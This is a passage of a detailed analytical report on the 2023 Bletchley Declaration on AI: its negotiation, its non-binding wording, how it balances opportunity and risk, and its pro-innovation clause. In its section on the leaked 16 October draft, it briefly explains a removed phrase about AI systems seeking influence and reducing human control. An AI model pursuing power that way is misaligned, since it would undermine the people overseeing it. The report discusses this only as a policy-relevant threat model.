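# Innovation, growth and national advantage in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration

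## The Bletchley summit and its declaration

The Bletchley Declaration is a short statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The United States and China both endorsed it. The declaration is best known for warning that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments also opened the text with AI's opportunities, welcomed efforts to promote economic growth, and said that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

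### The summit

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington for talks with President Biden. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised a meeting on the risks of AI and on how countries could reduce them together. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity on the scale of pandemics or nuclear weapons. Sunak appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and the civil servant Jonathan Black to lead formal talks with other governments, which began only in September, about two months before the summit.

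The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government's published guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included the leading American AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), Alibaba and Tencent from China, universities, campaign groups, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Kamala Harris represented the United States, Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. Companies and campaigners took part in the discussions, but only governments and the EU are parties to the declaration.

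Governments made two other agreements at Bletchley that are not in the declaration, though people often treat them as part of it. Clifford explained the arrangement to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). On the second day, Sunak chaired a session where "like-minded" countries and nine AI companies agreed that governments would test the next generation of models for extreme risks before release. China's minister was instead in a parallel session, where all 28 countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

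The UK government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with an alphabetical list of 28 countries and the EU. Because the EU appears among the countries, there has been some miscounting. *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, gave the total as 29 countries plus the EU. RNZ also reported that New Zealand had not signed because it had no representative at the summit, although the British guest list from the day before had included it. New Zealand joined the declaration on 23 October 2024.

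### A text without legal force

At the committee hearing, the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding. He called it a communiqué and "the sense of the countries". "It is not a treaty," he said, adding that it was a public statement and created no formal obligations beyond that.

The declaration's vocabulary supports his view. Lawyers who draft non-binding texts between states deliberately avoid certain treaty words. Jeremy Hill (2024), in *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions, terminology*, compared the two vocabularies for a workshop of government lawyers. Non-binding texts use "will" instead of "shall", "participants" instead of "parties" and "commitments" instead of "obligations", and they cast each provision as an expression of intent. The Bletchley text does not use "shall", "undertake" or "agree". The governments affirm, welcome, recognise,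 note and encourage. Their firmest verb is "resolve", which they use four times, each time about working together, keeping up a dialogue or supporting research. The declaration has no signature block, and its list of names appears under the words "The countries represented were".

A non-binding text like this can still have effects. In 2026 the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, agreed on a provisional definition under which non-binding agreements do not "as such" create rights or obligations under international law. The committee's chair, Rolf Einar Fife (2026), explained in *Non-legally binding international agreements* that "as such" leaves room for other consequences. For instance, lawyers may use a non-binding agreement as evidence of how states understand a treaty.

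The consequences of Bletchley that matter are political. The declaration records what a very mixed group of governments would accept in public. Clifford told MPs that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the talks began, and that the negotiators "had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" to find common ground that included both the US and China. The phrases in the declaration are ones that the US, China and the EU could all accept, but they may not have cared much about any given phrase, since governments can accept vague wording for quite different reasons.

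At the next summit, world leaders described their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024) as "building on the work laid out" at Bletchley. Governments also pick out the parts of the Bletchley Declaration they like. When New Zealand joined, its technology minister, Judith Collins, talked first about productivity, innovation and economic development. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, she said the declaration affirmed AI's potential "for society and for economies", and she presented safe and responsible use as the way to achieve it. Her summary fairly reflects the declaration's first paragraph but gives almost no hint of the fourth.

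Paraphrase can also make the declaration sound stronger than it is. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, telling MPs in a Commons debate on 9 November that the countries "agreed on the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability", along with fairness, privacy and several other matters. In the declaration, the governments only welcome "the recognition that" these matters need "to be addressed", which is considerably weaker. Much of what people have since claimed for Bletchley, on both safety and growth, overstates the text in a similar way.

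### What "frontier AI" means

The strongest warnings in the declaration apply to frontier AI, which the governments define in the fourth paragraph as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The main example is foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The definition also includes some narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task, if its capabilities could cause harm. A specialised tool for designing biological molecules might qualify.

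The definition uses the best models of the day as its standard, with no threshold of computing power or list of tests that a model must pass. It makes more sense to let that standard move with the technology than to read "today" literally as November 2023. The leading public model then was OpenAI's GPT-4, and by that standard a great many ordinary systems now count as frontier AI. The British hosts seem to have intended a moving standard, since their introduction to the summit, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), mentions work to establish where the frontier was and where it might advance to.

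The glossary in that introduction describes frontier AI as being at the cutting edge and "therefore offering the most opportunities but also presenting new risks". The declaration does not include this remark. It uses the word "frontier" only in connection with risk, safety research or the duties of developers, and it attributes the opportunities to AI in general. The British chair's summary blurs this distinction by crediting the declaration with a "shared ambition to unlock the significant potential of frontier AI", whereas the signatories wrote of the "transformative positive potential of AI".

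### The ten paragraphs in order

The published text has no paragraph numbers. This report numbers the declaration's paragraphs from 1 to 10, counting the two bullet points as part of paragraph 8, and uses those numbers for every later quotation.

1. AI's opportunities, the need for AI to be safe if people are to realise them, and a welcome for international work on growth, innovation and rights.
2. The spread of AI through daily life, and its possible uses in public services, science, clean energy and development.
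3. Risks in everyday uses, among them bias, loss of privacy and deceptive content.
4. The definition of frontier AI, the dangers of misuse and loss of control, and the warning of catastrophic harm.
5. The case for international cooperation, and the sentence on "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation.
6. The roles of governments, companies, civil society and academia, and support for developing countries.
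7. The special responsibility of those who develop frontier AI, including safety testing and openness about their plans.
8. A joint agenda on frontier risk, in two parts: shared scientific understanding and risk-based national policies.
9. Support for an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
10. A continuing global dialogue, more safety research so that people can enjoy the benefits, and a promise to meet again in 2024.

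The sentences about AI's benefits, growth, innovation and development are the *opportunity passages*. They fill most of paragraphs 1 and 2 and recur in 6 and 10. The *risk passages*, on harms and how to address them, run through paragraphs 3 and 4 and take up nearly all of 7, 8 and 9. Paragraph 5 contains both. Its sentence on regulation, the *pro-innovation clause*, is the only place where the governments make promoting innovation part of their advice on how to regulate.

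### What the hosts wanted from the summit

The British government published five objectives on 4 September 2023, in a UK government news story about its ambitions for the summit:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for further international collaboration on frontier AI safety;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
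4. areas for joint research on AI safety, including ways to evaluate models and new standards;
5. a showcase of how safe development will let people around the world use AI for good.

The first four objectives concern risk and cooperation. Only the fifth is about benefits, and it makes them depend on developers making the technology safe. The declaration opens with the same argument. At the summit, participants addressed the fifth objective mostly by exchanging ideas about health, education and climate. An £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, also came under this objective.

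None of the five objectives mentions economic growth or innovation. Growth does appear in the declaration, and the hosts certainly had it in mind, since the same news story put the prospect at up to $7 trillion over ten years. The government's introduction had limited the summit's main focus to misuse and loss of control, leaving bias, misinformation and mass automation chiefly to other international bodies and national processes, but bias and deceptive content appear in paragraph 3 of the declaration. The negotiated text was therefore broader than the hosts' agenda on both growth and everyday harms. Clifford would not discuss the content of the negotiations with MPs, and did not tell them which governments had asked for which words.

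### The later summits

The governments at Bletchley expected to meet again soon, and the AI Seoul Summit followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement on the second. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did sign at the following summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation.

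That summit, the third, was the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or Paris Statement. This time the United States refused to sign, as did the United Kingdom, which had convened the first summit. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty states and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

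The word "safety" had been dropped from the event's name by the Seoul summit and has not been restored. In November 2023 the British side had expected it to stay. When the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked whether the Korean and French meetings would be about safety or about AI more widely, Clifford replied that this was up to the hosts, but that they had accepted the event when Britain pitched it to them as "the AI safety summit". The French said much the same at the time. In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed a cycle of work on the risks that certain frontier models could cause, and said France would be happy to host the next summit in person.

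Paris looks like a break with Bletchley when compared with those expectations, but less clearly so when compared with the declaration itself. The declaration covered growth and innovation as well as catastrophic risk, so Paris may have shifted the emphasis between aims that the signatories had already combined. Whether it was a break or a shift in emphasis depends on how important the passages on opportunity were in 2023.

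## What the declaration says about opportunity and growth

The declaration discusses opportunity early but briefly. Most of the discussion is in paragraphs 1 and 2, which make up just under a fifth of the document's roughly 1,135 words. The rest is one sentence in paragraph 6 and part of another in paragraph 10. The governments' opening argument for safe AI is that people need it to get the benefits of the technology.

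### The passages in order

The Bletchley Declaration begins by saying that AI presents "enormous global opportunities" and has the potential to "transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity". Two sentences later, the signatories welcome international efforts so far to cooperate on AI to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development ...", protect human rights and freedoms, and build public trust in AI.

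The governments welcome cooperation that was already under way and hope it will bring growth, among other things. They do not promise growth, explain how AI would produce it or give any figures. Similar wording had already appeared in the first of the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which is headed "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". Britain belonged to the working groups that developed those principles, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*.

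In paragraph 2, the governments note that AI is already used in areas such as housing, employment, transport, health and justice, and they expect its use to spread. They affirm the need for safe development, and for AI's "transformative opportunities" to be "used for good and for all". The uses they list include public services such as health and education, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and climate. They also link these opportunities to human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans.

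Governments run or fund much of what is on that list, but it does not include business productivity, new companies or exports. Employment appears in the paragraph only as one of the areas where AI is already in use, and in paragraph 3 the governments say that AI also poses risks in those areas.

In paragraph 6 the governments welcome policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", which means building the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use AI for itself. They hope AI can then "support sustainable growth and address the development gap". This is the declaration's second and last mention of growth. The governments do not offer money or promise to share technology here.

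The declaration's last passage on opportunity opens paragraph 10. "In recognition of the transformative positive potential of AI", the governments resolve to keep up a global dialogue and to continue research on frontier AI safety. The research is meant to let people harness AI's benefits "responsibly for good and for all".

### Who stands to benefit

In nearly all of its sentences about opportunity and growth, the declaration describes benefits for everyone. It uses "the good of all" twice, "for good and for all" twice and "inclusive" six times. The governments want people to enjoy AI's opportunities "in our countries and globally", and developing countries are the only group of states they single out for help.

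The declaration does not use the language of national advantage, and it describes no state as leading, winning or catching up. It gives companies responsibilities, mostly for testing their models and being open about their plans, and never presents them as national champions. Governments usually compete for investment, but the declaration mentions it only once, in paragraph 4, where its acceleration is a reason to understand the risks urgently.

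The same governments talked differently elsewhere that autumn. On 17 October, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, Henshall (2023) reported in Time's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. At the summit, the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, told reporters that it would be "a failure for all of us" if a single country ended up with all the technology and companies. He was talking about the United States, according to the Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope*. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with China's minister and acknowledged the rivalry directly, saying that governments must look for global solutions "even as nations compete vigorously" (Hall and Ray, 2023, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*).

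The participants at Bletchley were therefore thinking about competition but left it out of what they agreed. This is roughly what one should expect, because twenty-eight countries that agree AI can bring prosperity could not agree on which of them should have most of it. The risk passages have a similar gap. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* points out that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only the threat from non-state actors, although officials in Washington worry a great deal about China. The hosts had gone to great trouble to invite China, a rival, and had little reason to let the meeting turn into an argument with it.

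For this reason, the absence of competitive language tells us little about what each government wanted. It is still useful for comparing later government statements with the 2023 declaration, which includes the idea of growth but not that of winning at AI.

### Safety as a condition of benefit

The declaration links benefit and risk in two different ways, and the difference is easy to miss because each link is only a few words long.

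Paragraph 1 of the Bletchley Declaration describes what AI could do for humanity, then continues: "To realise this, we affirm that, for the good of all, AI should be" safe. The benefits are the goal, and safety is a condition for reaching them. The UK government, which hosted the summit, made the same argument more bluntly in its introduction to the event: "To seize these opportunities however, we must grip the risks".

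Paragraph 3 begins "Alongside these opportunities, AI also poses significant risks". This wording presents the risks as separate from the benefits, so they would deserve attention even if AI had no benefits.

There are at least two reasons to believe the claim in paragraph 1. A large enough catastrophe would wipe out the benefits, and people will not use systems they distrust. The governments mention only the second reason, saying they want to build "public trust and confidence in AI systems to fully realise their potential".

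The argument from trust is persuasive for a hospital or a school, where AI achieves little if patients or parents refuse it, but much less so for the dangers in paragraph 4. A chatbot could be popular, trusted and useful while also helping someone build a biological weapon. Public confidence would not reveal that danger, and might hide it. For frontier AI, the condition depends instead on the argument from catastrophe, which the governments never spell out.

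The condition is also too strong if taken literally, because people in 2023 were getting plenty of benefit from AI systems that nobody could show to be safe. It is more plausible as a claim about the full benefits of AI over the long run.

The two connections also have different consequences for policy. Suppose a government decides that a safety measure sacrifices more benefits than it protects. If safety matters only because it delivers benefits, the government can drop the measure and still say that it is acting in the spirit of paragraph 1. That decision would be harder to reconcile with paragraph 3, where the governments affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing the risks without tying them to benefits. The signatories accepted both connections and did not rank them. In paragraph 10 they again treat safety as a condition for the benefits, because they say the purpose of safety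 research is to secure those benefits.

### Which half has the firmer promises

In the declaration, the governments generally "welcome" what others are doing or have done, "recognise" and "affirm" that something is true or needed, and "resolve" to do something themselves.

| Subject | Paragraph | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and innovation | 1 | welcome past efforts to cooperate |
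| Public uses of AI | 2 | affirm the need for them, together with safe development |
| Pro-innovation regulation | 5 | recognise that countries should consider it |
| Growth in developing countries | 6 | welcome policies that could help |
| Safe AI and the broad range of risks | 5 | resolve to work together |
| Frontier risks | 5 | resolve to intensify and sustain cooperation |
| Research on frontier AI safety | 9 | resolve to support an international network |
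| Global dialogue and further safety research | 10 | resolve to sustain the one and continue the other |

In the declaration, the governments use no verb firmer than "welcome" when they discuss growth. The strongest verb they apply to opportunity in paragraphs 1, 2 and 6 is "affirm", in a sentence in paragraph 2 where they also affirm the need for safe development.

In paragraph 10, the governments cite AI's positive potential as a reason to act, but they "resolve" only to keep talking and continue safety research. The British chair drew the same distinction on the summit's second day. According to the UK government's summary, the countries had reached a consensus on both AI's opportunities and its risks, but they saw a need to work together only on making frontier AI safe.

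The declaration makes firmer commitments about risk than about opportunity, mostly because it makes hardly any about opportunity. Even the commitments on risk are modest, since no government agreed to restrict a model, pass a law or spend a particular sum.

### Counting the words

A word count of the ten paragraphs, leaving out the title and the list of countries, gives the following totals.

| Word | Uses | Paragraphs |
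|---|---|---|
| risk, risks, risk-based | 18 | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| safe, safety | 15 | all ten |
| opportunities | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| innovation, pro-innovation | 2 | 1, 5 |
| growth | 2 | 1, 6 |
| benefits | 2 | 5, 10 |
| competition, race, leadership | 0 | none |

The declaration mentions risk six times as often as opportunity, and every paragraph contains some form of the word "safe". By these counts, it is overwhelmingly about risk and safety, which matches the evidence from its verbs.

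The size of the gap, though, depends heavily on which words are counted. The governments also wrote about "prosperity" and "wellbeing", and they used "potential" three times for the good that AI might do. Adding those to the four opportunity words in the table brings the total to 14. Adding "harm", "harmful" and "misuse" to "risk" gives 24. The ratio of risk words to opportunity words then falls from six to one to less than two to one, and neither way of counting is obviously right.

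Some words don't fit a single category. "Potential" appears five more times in connection with risks or impacts. "Development" sometimes means economic development and sometimes building AI systems. Of the 15 uses of "safe" or "safety", one is part of the name "AI Safety Summits", and several others are in sentences about how to obtain the benefits.

Word counts also don't measure emphasis. "Catastrophic" appears once in the declaration and "growth" twice, yet people remember "catastrophic". Nor do the counts show that the declaration mentions opportunities first, or that the governments welcome growth but resolve to study risk.

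### Wording from the G20

Much of the Bletchley Declaration's language on opportunity dates from less than two months earlier, when leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in New Delhi in September 2023. Their declaration included a short passage on AI headed "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All". Paragraph 10 of the Bletchley text ends its sentence on benefits with almost the same words.

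The list of concerns in paragraph 3, from human rights to data protection, also repeats the G20's list in the same order, with only small changes. Paragraph 2 ties AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, as the G20 leaders did, and the pro-innovation clause comes from the same G20 passage.

The G20 leaders said that AI "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy", which is more commercial than anything in the Bletchley text. They also promised to work together to "equitably share its benefits". The Bletchley text describes the benefits as "for all" but doesn't mention sharing them equitably. A poorer country could reasonably see that omission as a loss, since everyone can get some benefit while most of it goes to a few.

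Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Britain, belong to the G20, as does the EU. These governments had already accepted most of the ideas in the opportunity passages, often in the same words. Negotiators short of time tend to reuse language their governments have already approved, because they don't need to ask for permission again.

### The leaked draft of 16 October

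The wording on frontier risk had no such precedent, and it changed more. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft dated 16 October that Britain had circulated to the other participants and Bloomberg had seen. Officials hoped to settle the final wording by 25 October. Bloomberg published only excerpts. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, also reported on the draft, but it relied on Bloomberg's copy, so its report is not independent evidence.

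| Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must be" safe and responsible | AI "should be" safe and responsible |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
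| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| "transformative opportunities" | "transformative opportunities" |

Most of the changes make the text milder. The declaration drops the word "dangerous" everywhere that Bloomberg had quoted it. It also changes "must" to "should" in the central sentence of paragraph 1. "Must" remains only in paragraph 7, where the governments affirm that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle".

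The biggest loss in the final text is the reference to AI systems that seek influence for themselves. That phrase described a specific way people might lose control, in which a system could pursue power because it is useful for the system's other goals. The declaration now refers instead to problems of alignment, meaning whether a system does what people intend. Alignment covers that scenario, but also a chatbot that misunderstands an instruction. A reader who did not already know about the more alarming possibility would not learn about it from the declaration.

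*On the UK Summit*, a blog essay that judged the summit a success, complained that softer language had weakened the declaration on the issues that matter most. The excerpts support this complaint on loss of control, but less well on catastrophe, since "catastrophic" stayed in and "serious" harm is, if anything, slightly stronger than "significant" harm. Paragraph 1 has a weaker verb than the draft but gives safety more prominence. In the draft, "safe" was the second of four adjectives, after "human-centric", and in the final text it comes first in a phrase of its own.

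It is not known who asked for the changes. The UK government's introduction to the summit, last updated on 31 October, the day before the declaration came out, still contained the phrase "potentially dangerous capabilities". This suggests that other governments disliked the word "dangerous" and the hosts gave way, but British officials may also just not have thought to revise the page.

The draft is much less informative about growth. Bloomberg quoted only two words of the material on opportunity, "transformative opportunities", and said that the draft applied them particularly to public services like health, education, science and clean energy. The theme was therefore present more than two weeks before the summit, so the governments did not add the whole subject at the last moment to balance the warnings. A person familiar with the plans also told Bloomberg that it would be a prominent part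 of the event. But the excerpts do not show whether the draft already included the sentence on economic growth, the passage on developing countries or the pro-innovation clause. Nor do they show that the talks weakened the risk passages and left the opportunity passages unchanged, because almost everything Bloomberg quoted was about risk.

### What the EU, the United States and China wanted

The clearest evidence about the EU comes from the same leak. According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission was pushing for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and wanted any agreed approach to fit with the EU's AI Act, which was then close to completion. The declaration is compatible with both aims. It includes a good deal on collaboration, and the governments twice allow for policies that depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That phrase would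 suit the EU, but it would suit the United States and China equally well.

European officials were more ambitious in public. The Gulf Times quoted Vera Jourova, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying, "I came here to sell our AI Act." She did not expect other countries to copy the whole law, but warned that the battle would be lost if democracies became "rule-takers". The declaration does not promote the Act or repeat her warning.

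The Americans wanted a wider view of risk. On the summit's first day, Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London about harms that AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) contrasted the speech with the summit's agenda and reported that some attendees heard echoes of it in the closed sessions. Paragraph 3 of the declaration covers everyday harms, but much of it matches the G20 text, so it can't safely be credited to the Americans. American negotiators' requests on growth and innovation are not public.

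China's stated aims are the closest to the opportunity passages. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese delegation wanted to give developing countries more representation in AI governance, work to close gaps in technology and governance capacity, and give "equal importance to development and security". The delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched on 18 October, two days after the date on the leaked draft. *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* later summarised it as calling for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries.

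Paragraph 6, with its digital divide and development gap, resembles this. But Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were also at the summit, and they had their own reasons to want such a paragraph. The most distinctively Chinese demands are missing from the declaration, which has nothing on equal rights to AI, open-source models or export controls. Wu Zhaohui told the opening session that large and small countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for AI technologies to be available on open-source terms, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, one of the analysts who spoke to Henshall, took the remark about rights as a reference to American chip controls.

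Matt Clifford's account of his trip to Beijing before the summit makes it less likely that China was behind the softer language on loss of control. In ChinaTalk's interview *Matt Clifford*, he said talks there were more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave a presentation on AI systems that copy and improve themselves, and Clifford was struck by how closely the Chinese list of risks matched the Western one. Researchers do not speak for the foreign ministry, so this is not conclusive, but it does suggest that the Chinese side was familiar with the idea of losing control of AI.

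Britain could propose a text but had limited means of insisting on it, so to get agreement it had to write one that others could accept. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the country lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

### Is it a collection of platitudes?

*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the declaration as "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI". It says the declaration makes only one commitment, to work together for safe AI, and goes no further than the OECD's principles or UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

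Parts of this are too harsh. The governments "resolve" four times, and resolving to support a research network on frontier safety is somewhat more definite than resolving to work together. The comparison with UNESCO also leaves out that the United States was not a member in 2021 and rejoined only in July 2023. And the OECD's principles came from a group of mostly rich countries. CSIS lists nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, that belonged to none of the main groups then working on AI governance (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). It was new for those governments to endorse a warning about catastrophic harm.

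Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, offered the usual defence that firm commitments were never likely in the first text of its kind, especially a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals" with different legal systems. Clifford made a similar point to ChinaTalk, saying that Britain had said from the start that it expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin" and looked to Western countries for something more substantial. In his view, the global part was valuable because it put some agreed language on paper while China still felt behind in AI and was willing to talk. He doubted that even this would have been possible in May 2024.

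The evidence mostly supports the defence that agreement required breadth. The declaration leaves out the contested points: equal rights to AI, open source, chip controls, the AI Act as a model for others, and AI systems that seek influence. The Washington Post also observed that the governments issued the declaration near the start of the summit, which suggested that they had already gone as far as they could.

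Some of the praise for the declaration is overdone. Sim wrote in the South China Morning Post article *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that this was the first international agreement China and the United States had both signed since a 2018 deal on Arctic fishing. But the fishing deal was a treaty, while Bletchley was a communiqué, and both countries had already agreed to the G20's communiqué in September. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Clifford, called Bletchley an "easy case" because it is not hard to get people to say that a new technology is a big deal, and agreeing on limits would be harder. Clifford thought that was fair.

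The complaint about platitudes is strongest for the passages on opportunity. The governments largely repeated what the OECD and the G20 had said about growth, innovation and development, but in less detail, and they were less generous about sharing the benefits. On frontier risk, by contrast, they said something that many of them had not said together before.

The defence is also incomplete, because the need to satisfy rivals explains why the language on growth is vague but not why the governments included it. They could have agreed on a shorter text about frontier risk alone, which was the main subject of the hosts' own agenda. Hall and Ray suggest that rivals can unite more easily around distant, hazy risks than around present-day disputes, so a narrower text might have been easier to negotiate.

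Developing countries may have wanted something in return for signing a document about other countries' AI models, and the hosts may have wanted a hopeful opening. The simplest explanation is that most of the participants had already accepted very similar words in New Delhi, so repeating them required no new concessions. In that case, the language on growth is good evidence that no government at Bletchley objected to it, but weak evidence that any government came to the summit to pursue growth.

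## The clause on pro-innovation regulation

The governments gave their most direct advice on regulating AI in paragraph 5 of the declaration. After resolving to work together on AI's risks, they added, in the UK government's official text, that "countries should consider the importance of" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governing AI that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks associated with AI".

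A quick reader could take this for 28 countries and the EU endorsing light regulation, but they agreed to much less than that.

### How little the sentence asks

The wording is several steps weaker than a plain commitment would be:

1. Countries will take a pro-innovation approach.
2. Countries should take a pro-innovation approach.
3. Countries should consider a pro-innovation approach.
4. Countries should consider the importance of a pro-innovation approach.
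5. We recognise that countries should consider the importance of a pro-innovation approach.

The governments agreed only that countries "should consider the importance of" a pro-innovation approach. The clause is advice rather than a promise because it uses "should" instead of "will". The word "consider" lets a government follow that advice by thinking about a pro-innovation approach and rejecting it. "The importance of" weakens the clause further, since a government need only think about how much innovation matters. It could then pass the strictest AI law in the world and still comply.

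The governments also left "pro-innovation" undefined. It could mean few rules, but it could equally mean clear rules, research funding, or "sandboxes", where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. "Proportionate" usually means that the burden of a rule should match the size of the risk. The governments had warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI one paragraph earlier, so a proportionate approach to those models could be very demanding.

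The clause may not cover frontier AI. It begins "In doing so", which ties it to the previous sentence, about cooperation on "the broad range of risks posed by AI". The governments turn to "the specific risks most likely found in relation to frontier AI" only at the end of the paragraph, where they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". No sentence exempts frontier models from the pro-innovation approach, but the order of the paragraph suggests that the governments were writing about AI in general.

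### Unequal verbs

The clause describes regulation that maximises the benefits of AI but only takes the risks into account, so a government could weigh a risk and accept all of it. Digital ministers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had used stronger wording in April 2023, when they wanted AI policy to maximise the benefits while mitigating the risks.

One could defend the sentence by reading "the benefits" as benefits minus harms, so that a technology which causes a disaster would not count as maximising them. This reading mostly removes the imbalance. The same argument appears in paragraph 1, where safety is a condition of benefit.

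But the benefits and harms may fall on different people, which weakens this defence. A leading AI company's home country gets the jobs and tax revenue, while a cyberattack using the company's model might hit a hospital abroad. The clause does not specify whose benefits a government should maximise. Although the previous sentence of the Declaration refers to "the good of all", a government could count only its own citizens' gains without contradicting the clause.

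The clause is imbalanced, but that matters less because it is only a request that governments consider something. In paragraph 8, which is worded more strongly, the governments list "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety" as part of their agenda on frontier risk. Ensuring safety is a much higher standard than taking risks into account, and the word "innovation" does not appear in that paragraph.

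### "National circumstances"

The sentence after the clause gives an example of this approach, which "could include" sorting AI into classes of risk, "where appropriate", "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

The only specific technique the governments connected with pro-innovation regulation was sorting AI systems by risk. This was also the central method of the EU's AI Act, a long and strict statute that was then the most ambitious AI law in preparation. It is therefore an odd example if "pro-innovation" was meant as code for light rules.

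The reference to national circumstances leaves room for two countries to put the same system in different risk classes. Software that screens job applicants might count as high-risk in one country and as ordinary office software in another. In the next sentence, the governments give only mild support to a shared approach when they "note the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" on common principles and codes of conduct. The G7 had published such a code for developers of advanced AI two days before the declaration.

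Paragraph 5 applies the phrase "national circumstances" to the classification of risks, while paragraph 8 applies it to a country's whole policy and to the models that the governments considered most dangerous. In paragraph 8, the governments promise to collaborate on frontier risk "as appropriate", but they accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" and on each country's laws.

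Some of this flexibility is sensible. A country with no frontier developers has little use for a system of licensing them, and a country with few specialist regulators can't copy one that has dozens. Diplomats also know the phrase from the Paris climate agreement of 2015, under which countries take on different responsibilities "in the light of different national circumstances". But that treaty requires every country to submit a plan every five years and report on its progress, so others can see what it is doing and complain. The Bletchley governments set up nothing similar for AI policy. If one of them chose weaker rules, the others would have no agreed way to tell whether it was responding to its circumstances or trying to attract business.

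### Where the phrase came from

The obvious source of the term "pro-innovation" is British policy. On 29 March 2023, seven months before the summit, Michelle Donelan presented Parliament with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a UK government white paper, or formal statement of policy. The government had already used the term in the title of a policy paper in July 2022.

The general idea also had precedents outside British policy. In its 2019 AI principles, the OECD asked governments to review their regulations to encourage innovation and competition in trustworthy AI. G7 ministers meeting in April 2023 wanted regulation to preserve an "open and enabling environment" for developing AI.

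The closest match is in the passage on AI that G20 leaders had agreed in New Delhi.

| G20 leaders, September 2023 | Bletchley, November 2023 |
|---|---|
| "We will pursue" | "we recognise that countries should consider the importance of" |
| "pro-innovation" | "pro-innovation and proportionate" |
| "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks" | "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" |
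| "associated with the use of AI" | "associated with AI" |

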